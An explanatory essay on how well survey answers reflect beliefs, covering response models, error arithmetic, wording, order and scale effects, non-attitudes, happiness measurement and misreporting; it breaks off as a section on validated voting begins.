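# Survey answers as measures of belief: what people say and what they mean

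## What a survey answer is supposed to measure

In a survey, a researcher asks many people the same questions and counts and compares their answers. Governments use surveys to estimate unemployment, political parties use them to follow opinion, and companies that build AI language models collect people's ratings of the models' replies, which are a kind of survey answer. These uses all depend on answers reflecting what people think, want or do, and sometimes the answers reflect it poorly. Just after an election, about a quarter of nonvoters say they voted, according to *Do people mean what they say?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2001), an economics paper on how far researchers can use answers to subjective questions as data.

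A false claim to have voted is fairly easy to catch, because voting is an act that officials record. Most survey questions are about things that are harder to check. A survey writer can design a question to measure any of five things, which differ in what a researcher can later check the answer against.

| Target | What it is | Sample question | Possible comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | What a person takes to be true | Has unemployment risen this year? | The same person's answer when accuracy earns money |
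| Attitude | A favourable or unfavourable view of something | Do you approve of the new tax? | A second answer, or an anonymous one |
| Preference | A ranking of one thing above another | Would you rather have higher pay or a shorter week? | A choice between the two |
| Intention | A plan to act | Will you vote in November? | What the person does in November |
| Behaviour | What a person does or has done | Did you vote? | An official record |

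The row on beliefs omits official statistics because they show only whether a belief is correct. A person can sincerely hold an incorrect belief, so unemployment figures can't show whether she believes her answer about unemployment.

Attitudes and preferences are also easily confused. Economists and political scientists treat a preference as a relation between two things. Border's lecture notes, *Preference and Rational Choice*, give the example of someone who says "I prefer to ride my motorcycle", to which the natural reply is "Prefer it to what?" A person can approve of both better schools and lower taxes without revealing which she would give up for the other. A poll that asks only about schools measures an attitude, and a politician who reads the result as a preference is assuming a comparison that the poll didn't ask respondents to make.

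### From question to answer

In *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), the psychologists Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski divided answering into four steps: understanding the question, recalling relevant information, forming a judgment and choosing a reply. Something can go wrong at each step. Effortmark's *Book review*, by a specialist in form design, lists the smaller tasks that the psychologists placed under each one.

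To understand a question, a person has to work out its grammar, decide what information the researcher wants and connect the words to her own ideas. One of the book's examples is "When did Lydia tell Emily the telephone would be fixed?", which can refer to the time of the conversation or the time of the repair. Ordinary words can be ambiguous too. *What Do Happiness Data Mean?* asked people which parts of life and what period they had considered when answering common questions about happiness and life satisfaction, and whether they had counted other people's wellbeing. Their replies differed from what users of such data assume, and varied between social groups. Someone who takes "your life" to mean her family's life this month is truthfully answering a different question from the one the researcher intended.

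Neighbouring questions also affect how people interpret a question. In an experiment that Effortmark cites from the book, people rated both their happiness and their satisfaction with life. The two ratings were closer when the questions were in separate questionnaires than when they were side by side. According to the book, respondents who see two similar questions together assume that the researcher wants two different things.

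People remember events best when they are recent and mattered to them. The reviewer could say exactly what she had done on the Saturday of a cousin's wedding, but needed her diary to say what she had done the Thursday before. This is a problem for survey research, much of which concerns routine purchases, ordinary journeys and hours of television watched. When people can't remember the details, they estimate them from what they do remember. A habitual voter who missed one election could claim in good faith to have voted in it.

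At the judgment step, the person combines whatever has come to mind. For an attitude question, that may include an evaluation she formed long ago, an argument that has just occurred to her, and passing thoughts about how her answer will look. Some people have no view on the question but answer anyway, and survey researchers call the result a non-attitude. Others form a view on the spot, which is called a constructed preference. It is a real judgment, but it might have been different if other considerations had come to mind first.

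To choose a reply, a person fits her judgment to the options on the page and then sometimes edits it. Misreporting is editing in which she knowingly gives an answer that differs from what she believes. People often misreport to look good, and the distortion of answers towards what others would approve of is called social desirability bias. Effortmark describes people who struggle through a test of a website or product and then report that they were satisfied overall. They may be sparing the feelings of the person who asked, or they may have been satisfied, and the rating alone is not enough to tell which.

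Low effort can spoil any of the steps. A bored respondent skims the question, stops at the first memory and ticks the first option that seems acceptable, a habit that survey researchers call satisficing. The four-step account explains little about why people do this. In *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) looks back on the research that grew out of the account and concedes that the approach neglected motivational and social sources of error. He recommends supplementing it with the satisficing model and an account of the interview as a conversation governed by conversational rules. The steps are best read as a list of places where error can enter, since a person may skip some or go through them in a different order.

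### The error model

Researchers usually write the mismatch as a sum:

A = A* + e

In the equation A = A* + e, A is the attitude a person reports, A* is the attitude she holds, and e is error from any source. Writing an answer this way assumes that A* exists. A non-attitude has no A*, and for a constructed preference the value of A* depends on when and how the researcher asked. When people do hold a view, the equation is useful because the distortion in survey results depends much less on the size of e than on how it is spread across people.

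Suppose a researcher compares the average answers of two groups. The difference she sees is

The difference between two groups' average survey answers equals the true difference between the groups plus the difference between their average errors.

If e is random noise, such as slips of the pen and passing moods, it averages out to roughly zero in each group and the comparison is still valid. If e is a shift common to everyone, perhaps because the wording nudges all respondents equally towards yes, both groups' averages are wrong by the same amount, but the difference between them is correct. If e is linked to who the person is, so that its average differs between the groups, it remains in the result and can't be told apart from a difference of opinion.

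Suppose 30% of people in each of two groups support a policy. In group 1 everyone answers truthfully, so the survey shows 30%. In group 2 support is embarrassing and one supporter in three denies it, so the survey shows 20%. The researcher then reports a gap of 10 percentage points between groups with equal support. With 1,000 respondents in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points, so the false gap is more than five standard errors wide and would pass any ordinary test of statistical significance. Surveying 10,000 people in each group would not remove the gap and would make it look more certain. The same error can also hide a real difference. If true support in group 2 were 40% and one supporter in four denied it, both groups would show 30%.

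If supporters in both groups had kept quiet at the same rate, each group would have shown 20% support, and the researcher would have underestimated support but compared the groups correctly. Random slips distort the results of a yes-or-no question slightly more than the formula suggests, because a supporter's slip can only lower the total and an opponent's can only raise it. If one person in ten ticks the wrong box, true support of 30% appears as 34%, made up of 27 points from supporters who answered correctly and 7 from opponents who slipped. True support of 50% still appears as 50%, so a real difference of 20 points between two such groups would shrink to 16.

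Survey error can differ between groups even when everyone answers honestly, because groups may read the question differently, as the respondents in *What Do Happiness Data Mean?* did, or because their memories may differ. *Measurement*, a chapter on ageing and self-report, makes this point about comparisons of old and young people. Normal ageing changes the mental processes behind an answer, so an age difference in reported attitudes may be a true difference, a difference in how people arrived at their answers, or a mixture of the two in unknown proportions.

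### Benchmarks, and the case of choice

No one observes A* directly. To find an error, a researcher has to compare the answer with a benchmark, such as an official record, a paid choice, a second answer or later behaviour. The size of the gap depends on which benchmark she picks. Suppose a woman tells an interviewer that she wants to eat less meat. If she says the same a month later, there is no gap between her two answers, but there is a large gap between her answers and her grocery receipts if she still buys as much meat as ever. Yet the receipts also reflect her habits, the price of the alternatives and the tastes of whoever cooks, so they can show that she has not cut down without showing that she did not want to.

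An outside benchmark for feelings is hard to find. Andreoni, Bernheim and Jia (2024), in *Do People Report Happiness Accurately?*, tried to get around this by asking people both how happy an event would make them (or had made them) and how they would answer a survey question about their happiness afterwards. The method is ingenious, but it still compares one self-report with another.

Economists have traditionally used revealed preferences as their benchmark and have trusted them far more than stated preferences. An observer infers revealed preferences from choices that have consequences for the chooser, while people express stated preferences in words, ratings or imagined choices. One reason for the greater trust is that a person gives up money to buy an umbrella but gives up nothing by saying she would buy one. Another is the history of the discipline, which *The Specter of Revealed Preference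 Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson. Most economists of the time thought it impossible to measure utility, the satisfaction a person gets from goods, and Samuelson wanted to rebuild the theory of demand on observable choices alone. By 1950 Hendrik Houthakker had shown that, with suitable consistency conditions on choices, the new theory had the same implications for demand as the old one. Later work showed how to construct a utility function from a finite set of observed choices, which lets economists make predictions about situations they haven't observed. Choices are also economists' main evidence, and those who equate preference with choice don't have to defend an inference from one to the other.

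The equation is weak because a choice shows what someone wants only to an observer who knows what she believed. Beck repeats the philosopher Johanna Thoma's example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because he believes it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will predict his later choices badly. Such mistakes can be common and systematic. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) distinguish "behavioural preferences", the ranking that would account for a person's choices, from "mental preferences", her actual attitude to the options. They argue that economists have no reason to assume in advance that the two coincide. In one of their examples, a manager receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order, ignores the contents and picks A because that file is on top. An observer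 wrongly concludes that he thinks A is the better candidate. A person following a faulty rule of thumb could even consistently choose whatever makes her least happy. Her choices would then fit a preference ranking exactly, but that ranking would be the reverse of her real one.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has argued that even careful choices, free of mistakes and rules of thumb, need not reveal what a person prefers, in work that runs from *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) to *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). His 1977 essay "Rational Fools", which *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) quotes, separates two ways of caring about other people. If the knowledge that someone is being tortured makes you ill, you act from sympathy, and helping the victim also makes you feel better. If the knowledge doesn't make you feel worse, but you think the torture is wrong and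 are ready to act, you act from commitment. Commitment, Sen writes, "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". An observer who assumes that a person acting from commitment chose what was best for herself will be wrong, even though she chose deliberately and without error.

*Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* discusses Sen's example of the last apple, which extends the objection to the formal theory. A dinner guest who finds one apple left in the bowl takes nothing, out of politeness, but takes one when there are two. The standard consistency condition, in Rubinstein and Salant's version, requires that someone who picks an option from a set also pick it from any smaller part of that set that includes it. The guest violates this condition because she picked an apple when she could have had that apple, another apple or nothing, but refused the same apple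 when the only alternative was nothing. No single ranking of apples and nothing can produce both choices, although her wants and her manners never changed. Sen concludes that an observer cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

A more radical defence of the economists' position makes it true by definition. Hausman (2012), a philosopher who rejects this move, quotes the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer as saying that in the standard approach "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonyms. If a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices, no choice can misrepresent it. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the opposite view, that preferences are real states of mind which scientists have to infer from their effects, much as they infer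 electrons. Whichever view is right, defining preferences as choices removes the question of whether people get what they want, which is usually why a researcher asked about preferences.

It also leaves out wants that a person's own choices cannot reveal. Rubinstein and Salant describe a game in which two players each pick a or b. Both players most want to match on a, and their second choice is to match on b. A player's moves can show that she wants to match the other player, but not that she would rather match on a, because she does not control what the other player picks. People also have preferences between summer and winter, and may care about the result of an election in which they have no vote. Researchers must rely mostly on what people tell them to learn about such wants.

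## Asking again, rewording the question and asking what was meant

The cheapest way to check a survey answer is to compare it with another survey answer. A researcher can ask the same people the same question twice, give two versions of it to two random halves of a sample, or ask people what they took it to mean. These comparisons need no official records, and one of the most famous is almost as old as national opinion polling.

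### Different words

Donald Rugg compared two wordings of a question in *Experiments in Wording Questions* (1941). Interviewers asked one sample of Americans whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, and asked another sample whether it should allow them. In the first sample, 46% said the country should forbid the speeches. In the second, 62% said it should not allow them. These percentages include people who gave no opinion in the total, and the gap between them is 16 points. Accounts that leave those people out give 54% and 75%, a gap of 21 points.

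Forbidding a speech and not allowing it are logically equivalent, but many respondents evidently see a difference. Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not Forbidding Isn't Allowing*, traced the gap mainly to indifferent people, who tended to say no to both questions, perhaps because forbidding and allowing both sound like taking a stand. Holleman (2000), in *The Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, concluded that the two wordings measure the same attitude and that the verb affects how people convert it into a yes or a no. If she is right, the gap could have appeared in Rugg's samples even if every respondent had a view and answered honestly. Pollsters still can't say what share of the public would ban such speeches, but they can track changes by repeating one wording. When Schuman and Presser asked both versions again in the 1970s, for *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), support for a ban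 had fallen under both wordings and the gap remained.

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) also repeated the experiment on a much larger scale in *Investigating variation in replicability*. They gave the same set of short web-based studies to 36 separate samples, 6,344 people in all. They found the forbid/allow difference again, and it was larger than in Rugg's data. Its size varied from sample to sample, but very little of the variation depended on whether people took part in the United States or abroad, or in a laboratory or online.

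Two other wording effects also held in the same project. In one, participants imagined a disease expected to kill 600 people and chose between a programme with a certain outcome and a gamble. Some read that the first programme would save 200 people and others that 400 people would die under it, which is the same outcome. People were more willing to gamble when they read about deaths. In the other, participants agreed more with a quotation praising "a little rebellion, now and then" when they thought George Washington had said it than when they thought Osama bin Laden had. The second result need not reflect confusion, because knowing who said the sentence helps a reader work out what "rebellion" means in it, and the two groups may have been judging different ideas. The effect was stronger in American samples than elsewhere, as one would expect if it depends on what people associate with the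 two names.

### Different neighbours

The order of the questions can matter as much as their wording. *The Current Status of American Public Opinion* (Hyman and Sheatsley, 1950) describes an experiment that asked Americans whether communist countries should let American reporters in and allow them to send back the news, and whether the United States should do the same for communist reporters. When the question about communist reporters came first, 37% would admit them, compared with 73% when it came second. People who had just demanded access for their own side's reporters apparently found it hard to refuse the other side's. Schuman and Presser found a smaller gap in 1980, 55% against 75%, because more people were by then willing to admit communist reporters even when that question came first. Klein and colleagues found the effect again when they replaced the communist countries with North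 Korea, or with another suitable country where the participants were not American.

The first question reminded people of the principle that both sides should follow the same rule, and some of them cared about it once they had thought of it. Their answers were constructed preferences rather than mistakes, so it would be odd to treat the 37% as the true figure and the 73% as a distortion.

The result of a better-known order experiment has held up less well. Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1988), in *Priming and Communication*, asked American students how happy they were with life in general and how many dates they had been on in the past month. When the general question came first, the correlation between the two answers was −0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. When the dating question came first, it was 0.66. The usual interpretation is that students who had just counted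 their dates judged their whole lives by them. Many writers have cited the result as evidence that people make up happiness ratings on the spot from whatever is on their minds.

Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1991) ran a closely related study, asking 100 people about their satisfaction with their relationship and with life as a whole. The correlation was 0.67 when the relationship question came first and 0.32 when it came second. In another version, a lead-in introduced both questions together, and the correlation fell to 0.18 even though the relationship question came first. People seem to have left their relationship out of the general answer because they had already covered it, much as a man who has just told a friend about his wife will talk about the children if the friend then asks how the family is.

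In a second international project, *Many Labs 2* (2018), Klein and many collaborators compared the two question orders again with 7,460 people and found almost no difference. The correlation was 0.38 with the relationship question first and 0.44 with it second, a small gap in the opposite direction from the original. Other tasks might have interfered, but among the 470 people who answered these questions before anything else, both correlations were 0.41. The original groups were so small that the true effect could have been anything from slight to very large, and the new estimate is far more precise. FORRT's *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, the entry for the 1991 paper in a public database of replications, lists no other attempt. The dating experiment is a different study with different questions, so this failure makes its result doubtful without refuting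 it. The correlations of about 0.4 in both orders also mean that people who are happier with their relationships tend to be more satisfied with life, whichever question they hear first.

Answers to happiness questions can still depend on the questions that come before them. In *The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of Americans*, Deaton (2012) studied a daily Gallup poll in which people rated their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. For a time, only some respondents were asked about politics just before the ladder question. They rated their lives lower than the others did, and the gap was much larger than the fall in the average rating at the worst point of the crisis. Anyone who compared the poll's averages from before and after the political questions were added would have mistaken the effect of a new questionnaire for a fall in Americans' well-being.

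Some kinds of context appear to make no difference. In the 2014 project, pictures containing an American flag did not make people's political views more conservative, and a faint background of hundred-dollar bills did not make them more approving of the social system, although earlier studies had reported both effects. In the later project, Klein had participants unscramble sentences containing words about heat or cold and then rate their concern about global warming on a four-point scale. Among 4,204 people, the average rating was 2.47 after heat words and 2.50 after cold words. In these studies, earlier material changed people's answers when it was relevant to the question, but not when it was incidental.

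### Different scales

People also take information from the response options. Schwarz, Hippler, Deutsch and Strack (1985), in *Response Scales*, asked 132 German adults how much television they watched each day. One group's options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other's ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half ...". In the first group 16.2% reported more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% in the second. (Bertrand and Mullainathan give the second figure as 32%.) With 132 people the 21-point difference is uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 7 to 36 points, but Klein and colleagues found the effect again.

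Few people count their television hours, so most have to estimate. Many assume that the researcher knows how much people usually watch and has put that amount near the middle of the scale. A person who thinks of herself as an average viewer then picks a middle option, whatever number is printed there. People also report more physical symptoms, psychiatric symptoms, health behaviours and negative emotions on scales with higher numbers, and *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* gives the same explanation for these results. A clinic that puts higher numbers on its symptom form can therefore appear to have sicker patients.

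The television answers also show that reports of behaviour, like reports of attitudes, can be unreliable. The number of hours a person watches is a fact, but respondents reported it by combining a vague memory with a guess about other people.

### Opinions about nothing

The experiments so far asked about real subjects. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and his colleagues reported asking people in the Cincinnati area whether the government should repeal the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which does not exist. About a third gave an opinion. The share was far smaller when the interviewer first asked whether the respondent had an opinion. The *Washington Post* put the question to a national sample in 1995, and 43% gave an opinion, with 24% for repeal and 19% against.

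Sturgis and Smith (2010) found in *Fictitious Issues Revisited* that a significant minority of respondents in Britain gave opinions on non-existent policies. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to do so, and people who knew more about politics were less likely. This pattern does not fit well with the simplest explanation, that people dislike admitting ignorance and pick an answer at random. Sturgis and Smith concluded that respondents work out what the question probably means and then answer in light of their party loyalties and current political debates. For example, someone who distrusts the government and hears of a "Public Affairs Act" can reasonably guess that it gives officials more power, and oppose it. Her answer may reflect a real attitude to government even though she has no attitude to the Act.

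Questions about fictitious policies therefore measure how easily a questionnaire produces opinions. The share of people who answer them isn't a direct estimate of how many answers about real policies are empty. If a third of people answer a question about an imaginary law, it doesn't follow that a third of answers about income tax are worthless. Offering a "no opinion" option reduces the number of answers a survey collects, but it removes many of the emptiest ones.

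### The same question two years later

A more direct way to look for empty answers is to measure test-retest consistency, which is how often people give the same answer when asked the same question again later. The political scientist Philip Converse did this in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), using a panel of Americans interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

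People sometimes change their minds, so instability alone doesn't show that their answers were empty. But if people were gradually changing their views, their 1960 answers should have resembled their 1956 answers less than their 1958 ones. On the question of whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. From this, Converse inferred that the public consisted of a small group with firm opinions and a large group who answered as if at random. He put the firm group at less than a fifth of the public on that question, and called the other group's answers non-attitudes.

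A simplified version of his model shows the arithmetic. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that opinion is evenly divided, that a share s of people always give the same answer, and that everyone else tosses a coin. The proportion who give the same answer twice is

s + (1 − s)/2

If 65% of people match, s is 30%, and the remaining 70% have no view.

Christopher Achen drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same panel in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975). He assumed that people do hold lasting attitudes and that vague questions add random error to their answers. In the simplest form of this account, everyone has a fixed view and reports it correctly with probability p. The proportion who give the same answer twice is

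p² + (1 − p)²

This is 65% when p is about 0.77. In this case, everyone has an attitude and gives their true answer about three times in four.

John Zaller proposed a third account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He held that most people have considerations both for and against a policy, and answer by averaging the few that come to mind. Suppose that 70% of a woman's considerations favour higher welfare spending, and that she recalls three of them and goes with the majority. She will be in favour 78% of the time, and will give the same answer in two interviews about 66% of the time. Her answers vary because she is ambivalent. She has a lasting balance of considerations, but no single true answer that she reports with error.

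All three accounts can thus produce Converse's 65%, and a third interview does little to distinguish them. When a question has only two answers, a person's three replies either all match or contain exactly one matching pair, so the share of people who give the same answer all three times follows from the share who match in each pair of interviews. If 65% match in each pair, 47.5% match in all three, whichever account is right. A fourth interview separates the simple models only slightly. Converse's model predicts that 39% of people will give the same answer all four times, and the simplest version of Achen's predicts 36%.

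Three interviews can separate random error from real change, under some assumptions. Let r₁₂ be the correlation between the first and second sets of answers, and so on. If the errors in different interviews are unrelated and equally large, then

reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) / r₁₃

where reliability is the share of the variation in the answers that comes from something lasting in the people. Suppose that all three correlations are 0.4. The formula gives a reliability of 0.4, and no one's underlying position has changed at all. If the first two correlations are 0.4 and the third is 0.16, the reliability is 1, and the instability is entirely real change. The panel looked much more like the first case. After correcting for unreliability in this general way, Achen found that attitudes were very stable over the four years. He also found that the amount of error had little to do with a person's education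 or interest in politics, which is why he blamed the questions.

The correction identifies a stable component in people's answers but doesn't show what it is. Some people agree with most statements that interviewers read to them, and others answer any question about government according to their party. Either habit would produce a stable component, and the formula would count it as an attitude to electric power and housing.

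If vague questions were the only reason people's answers change, political professionals' answers should be unstable too. Jennings (1992), in *Ideological Thinking among Mass Publics and Political Elites*, found that delegates to American party conventions gave considerably more stable answers than ordinary citizens did, which favours Converse. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged each person's answers to many questions on the same broad subject so that random errors would largely cancel out. The averages were far more stable than single answers, and about as stable as people's party loyalties, which favours Achen. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, found that people's views are stable mainly when they know which positions go together ideologically and agree with their party. They estimated that about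 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

The best support for Zaller's account comes from studies that did more than repeat the question. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, analysed interviews in which people also described what had come to mind as they answered. Many mentioned considerations on both sides of an issue, and those people were more likely to change their answers later. The account also explains the experiment with the foreign reporters, where the share who would admit communist reporters could have doubled because a question reminded everyone of the same principle. Random error around a fixed attitude could not have produced that change, because it should cancel out across a large sample.

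All three kinds of people probably exist, in proportions that vary with the issue. Someone asked about the regulation of electric power is more likely to be answering at random than someone asked about abortion. The same ambiguity arises when repeated ratings collected for other purposes differ, such as when a company's annotators compare the same two AI replies a month apart.

### Asking what people had in mind

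Repeating a question doesn't show what respondents mean by their answers, so some researchers have asked them directly. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, the economist Daniel Benjamin and his colleagues asked people what they consider when they rate their happiness. Economists who use such ratings often assume that they measure a person's own present wellbeing. Others assume that they cover her whole life or her future, and many papers don't specify. The difference matters because a measure of present wellbeing would miss most of the benefit of a pension.

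In the first of two surveys, in 2014, 3,040 Americans each answered one of eight questions about their wellbeing and then used sliders to show how much various things had affected their answer. The median person took 12.6 seconds to answer the wellbeing question. Income and financial security had the greatest weight on average, followed by family life, physical health, mental health and security about the future. People over 55 put physical health first. When asked about time, people gave more weight to "right this moment" than to the rest of the day, and for most of the questions they gave more weight to the present than to their entire lives. It is hard to believe that anyone cares more about the next few minutes than about the rest of her life, so the ratings can't simply be people's assessments of their lives as a whole.

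The sliders were hard to interpret because careless answers would pull every average towards the middle. In the second survey (2022), Benjamin and colleagues therefore gave 1,497 people 100 points to divide between periods of time, and another 100 to divide between themselves and other people. They trained participants to separate what a question asked about from what had affected their answer. For example, a person who rated only her past week should assign all her points to that week, even if it was bad because of something years earlier.

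For the ordinary questions about happiness, life satisfaction, personal wellbeing and family wellbeing, people assigned only 47% to 58% of the points to the past week. Most of the other points went to earlier periods, and 11% to 14% of the total went to the future. For the question "Overall, how happy did you feel yesterday?" they assigned 88% to the past week. When dividing points among people, respondents gave themselves 77% for the happiness question and 72% for life satisfaction, and gave much of the rest to their families. Changing "your overall personal well-being" to "the overall well-being of you and your family" reduced the share they gave themselves from 84% to 40%.

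These differences can distort comparisons between groups. In the second survey, people aged 18 to 35 assigned 10 more points to the past week than people over 55 did. Suppose a young man and an older man would each rate the past week 4 out of 10 and the rest of their lives 8. If the young man gives the week 60% of the weight and the older man gives it 50%, they will report 5.6 and 6.0. A researcher would see a difference in happiness, although the men differ only in how they read the question. The age difference was much weaker for the question about yesterday, which leaves less room for interpretation. However, the two surveys did not find differences between the same groups. In the first, men and employed people gave more weight to their whole lives, while in the second the clearest differences were by age and income. The evidence that groups can read a question differently is therefore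 stronger than the evidence about which groups do.

When asked what they meant, people may not know how they arrived at an answer and may invent a plausible account. Benjamin and colleagues accept that introspection can miss influences that people are unaware of or unwilling to admit. But they point out that anyone who uses happiness ratings already relies on introspection, and that recalling what you were thinking about is arguably easier than rating your life on a scale of 0 to 10. They also found that the weights people gave to 12 aspects of life had a correlation of 0.77 with the importance of similar aspects in an earlier study, in which different respondents made hypothetical choices. That is reassuring about what people considered, but it can't rule out an influence such as Gallup's political questions, which few respondents would think to mention.

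### What people would feel and what they would say

Happiness ratings can be wrong because of misreading or deliberate misreporting. Andreoni and colleagues looked for deliberate misreporting with their paired questions about feeling and reporting. For example, people in relationships imagined a break-up within the next week. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated how happy they would feel two months later and how happy they would say they were if asked in a survey then.

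On average, the 466 people who answered expected to report 0.57 points more happiness than they expected to feel, which is more than a third of a standard deviation. About half expected to overstate their happiness and 13% to understate it. The gap was 0.49 points for the death of a loved one and 0.01 for a promotion, and there was no clear gap for getting a dream job. People who had recently been through a break-up reported a similar gap, 0.61 points, when asked about the past.

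One weakness of this design is that someone asked how she would feel, and then what she would say, may assume that the researcher expects two different answers. The same conversational rule can widen the difference between answers to neighbouring questions about happiness and satisfaction. Andreoni and colleagues had randomised the order, so they could compare the first answers of people asked about feeling first with the first answers of people asked about reporting first. The gap was still 0.73 for an imagined break-up and 0.78 for an imagined death. For actual break-ups it was only 0.24, with too few people to distinguish it from zero.

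They also tested the method where they knew the truth for a group, though not for any individual. In an online survey, 202 people tossed a coin ten times and received ten cents for each head they reported. The average should have been 5.0 heads, but they reported 5.59. A separate group of 212 people read a description of the task and predicted what they would report, averaging 5.57. People can apparently predict their own dishonesty quite well, although the margin of error on the difference was about a third of a head in either direction, which is large beside an exaggeration of 0.59. Lying for a few cents also differs from telling a stranger that you are coping, so the result may not apply to that kind of answer.

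If the happiness gaps are real, they would bias comparisons between events, because they depend on the event. People who had suffered a loss would exaggerate their happiness while people who had been promoted would not, so the survey would make losses look less harmful than they are. Psychologists have long reported that people adapt to misfortune better than others expect. In these data, people who had recently been through a break-up reported being 1.44 points happier than other people expected to be after a break-up, and misreporting of 0.57 points would account for 40% of that difference. For bereavement, misreporting would account for 22%.

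### The same number from different people

Two people can understand a question the same way and answer it honestly, yet mean different things by a 7 on a rating scale. Researchers usually look for this by giving everyone the same thing to rate. King, Murray, Salomon and Tandon (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in their government. The Chinese respondents reported having more, although Mexican voters had recently removed a party that had governed for about seventy years. Respondents also rated short descriptions of imaginary people with more or less political influence. When the researchers compared each person's self-rating with that person's ratings of the descriptions, the Mexican respondents ranked higher than the Chinese.

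This correction works only if everyone understands the descriptions the same way and judges others by the standards they use for themselves. The problem may be milder within one country. Oswald (2008), in *On the Curvature of the Reporting Function from Objective Reality to Subjective Feelings*, asked people to rate how tall they were and compared the ratings with their heights. The relationship was close to a straight line, so an extra centimetre raised the rating by about the same amount for short and tall people. Height is easier to judge than happiness, but the result suggests that people tend to treat the steps of a scale as equal.

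That suggestion matters because of an argument Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang make in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). Surveys often offer three answers, such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". Researchers number them 1, 2 and 3 and compare the averages of different groups. But the answers give only an order, and the step from "pretty" to "very" may not be the same size as the step from "not too" to "pretty". The table shows what can happen with two imaginary groups.

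| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Not too happy | 10% | 25% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 35% |
| Very happy | 30% | 40% |
| Average with scores 1, 2, 3 | 2.20 | 2.15 |
| Average with scores 1, 2, 4 | 2.50 | 2.55 |

Group A is happier on the usual numbering, and group B is happier if the top step is twice as large. Both numberings are consistent with everything the respondents said.

The reversal in the table is possible because group B has more people at both ends. If one group had fewer people at the bottom and more at the top, no renumbering of the three answers could reverse the order. Bond and Lang argue that even this would not settle the matter, because happiness varies among the people who tick the same box. Researchers commonly assume that it follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Replace each person's happiness H with e^(cH), where c is a positive number. This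 keeps everyone in the same order and stretches the upper end. The new average is

e^(cμ + c²σ²/2)

The term in σ² grows faster than the term in μ as c increases, so with enough stretching the group with the wider spread has the higher average. For example, if one group has a mean of 5.1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 1.2, setting c = 0.5 changes the averages to 14.5 and 14.6, which reverses the order. If the happier group has the wider spread, stretching the lower end of the scale can reverse the order instead. Under the bell-curve assumption, the order is protected from reversal only when the groups have exactly equal spreads. Bond and Lang examined nine well-known findings, including the ranking of countries by happiness and the effects of marriage and children, and showed that they could reverse each one.

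The replies mostly concern how strange the stretching has to be. In the example with c = 0.5, moving from 7 to 8 has to count for about 12 times as much as moving from 2 to 3. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, argue that people use such scales in a roughly linear way, as they do with height. Using German data, they found that reversals were either impossible or implausible for almost all the standard variables they examined. Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, used response times as some indication of how happiness varies within a category, since a person well inside the range for "very happy" should answer faster than one near its border. Their evidence contradicted the usual assumptions in some cases but mostly supported the conclusions researchers had drawn from them.

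Another reply is to compare medians, since the person in the middle of a group stays in the middle however one stretches the scale. With only three categories, the medians often tie, as they do in the table, where the middle person in each group is "pretty happy". Bond and Lang are right that the answers alone cannot prove which group is happier on average. But their strongest reversals assume that people use the scale in a way for which there is little evidence, and ratings of job satisfaction do at least predict who will quit. A small difference between groups with very different spreads deserves much more suspicion than a large one between groups with similar spreads.

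### When the answers agree

Consistent answers are easy to mistake for accurate ones. A German who watches an average amount of television and is given the low scale may choose the same middle option this month and next. Her test-retest consistency would be perfect, but both estimates would be wrong. Someone who always takes "your life" to mean her family's life will be just as consistent, and so will a widow who tells every interviewer that she is doing well.

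Rewording the question can expose the first of these people, and asking what she had in mind can expose the second. The widow is harder to find because she can give the same answer to every further question. So can a nonvoter who claims to have voted, but there is an official record of what she did.

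## Answers checked against records or given anonymously

American states keep lists of registered voters that show which elections each person voted in, but not whom they voted for. A researcher who knows a survey respondent's name, address, sex and year of birth can look her up and check her answer about whether she voted, which is called validation. In the 1980s the National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, sent staff to local election offices to search the paper files. Commercial firms now merge the state lists into national ones, mainly for political campaigns, and match survey respondents to them by computer.

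### Who says they voted

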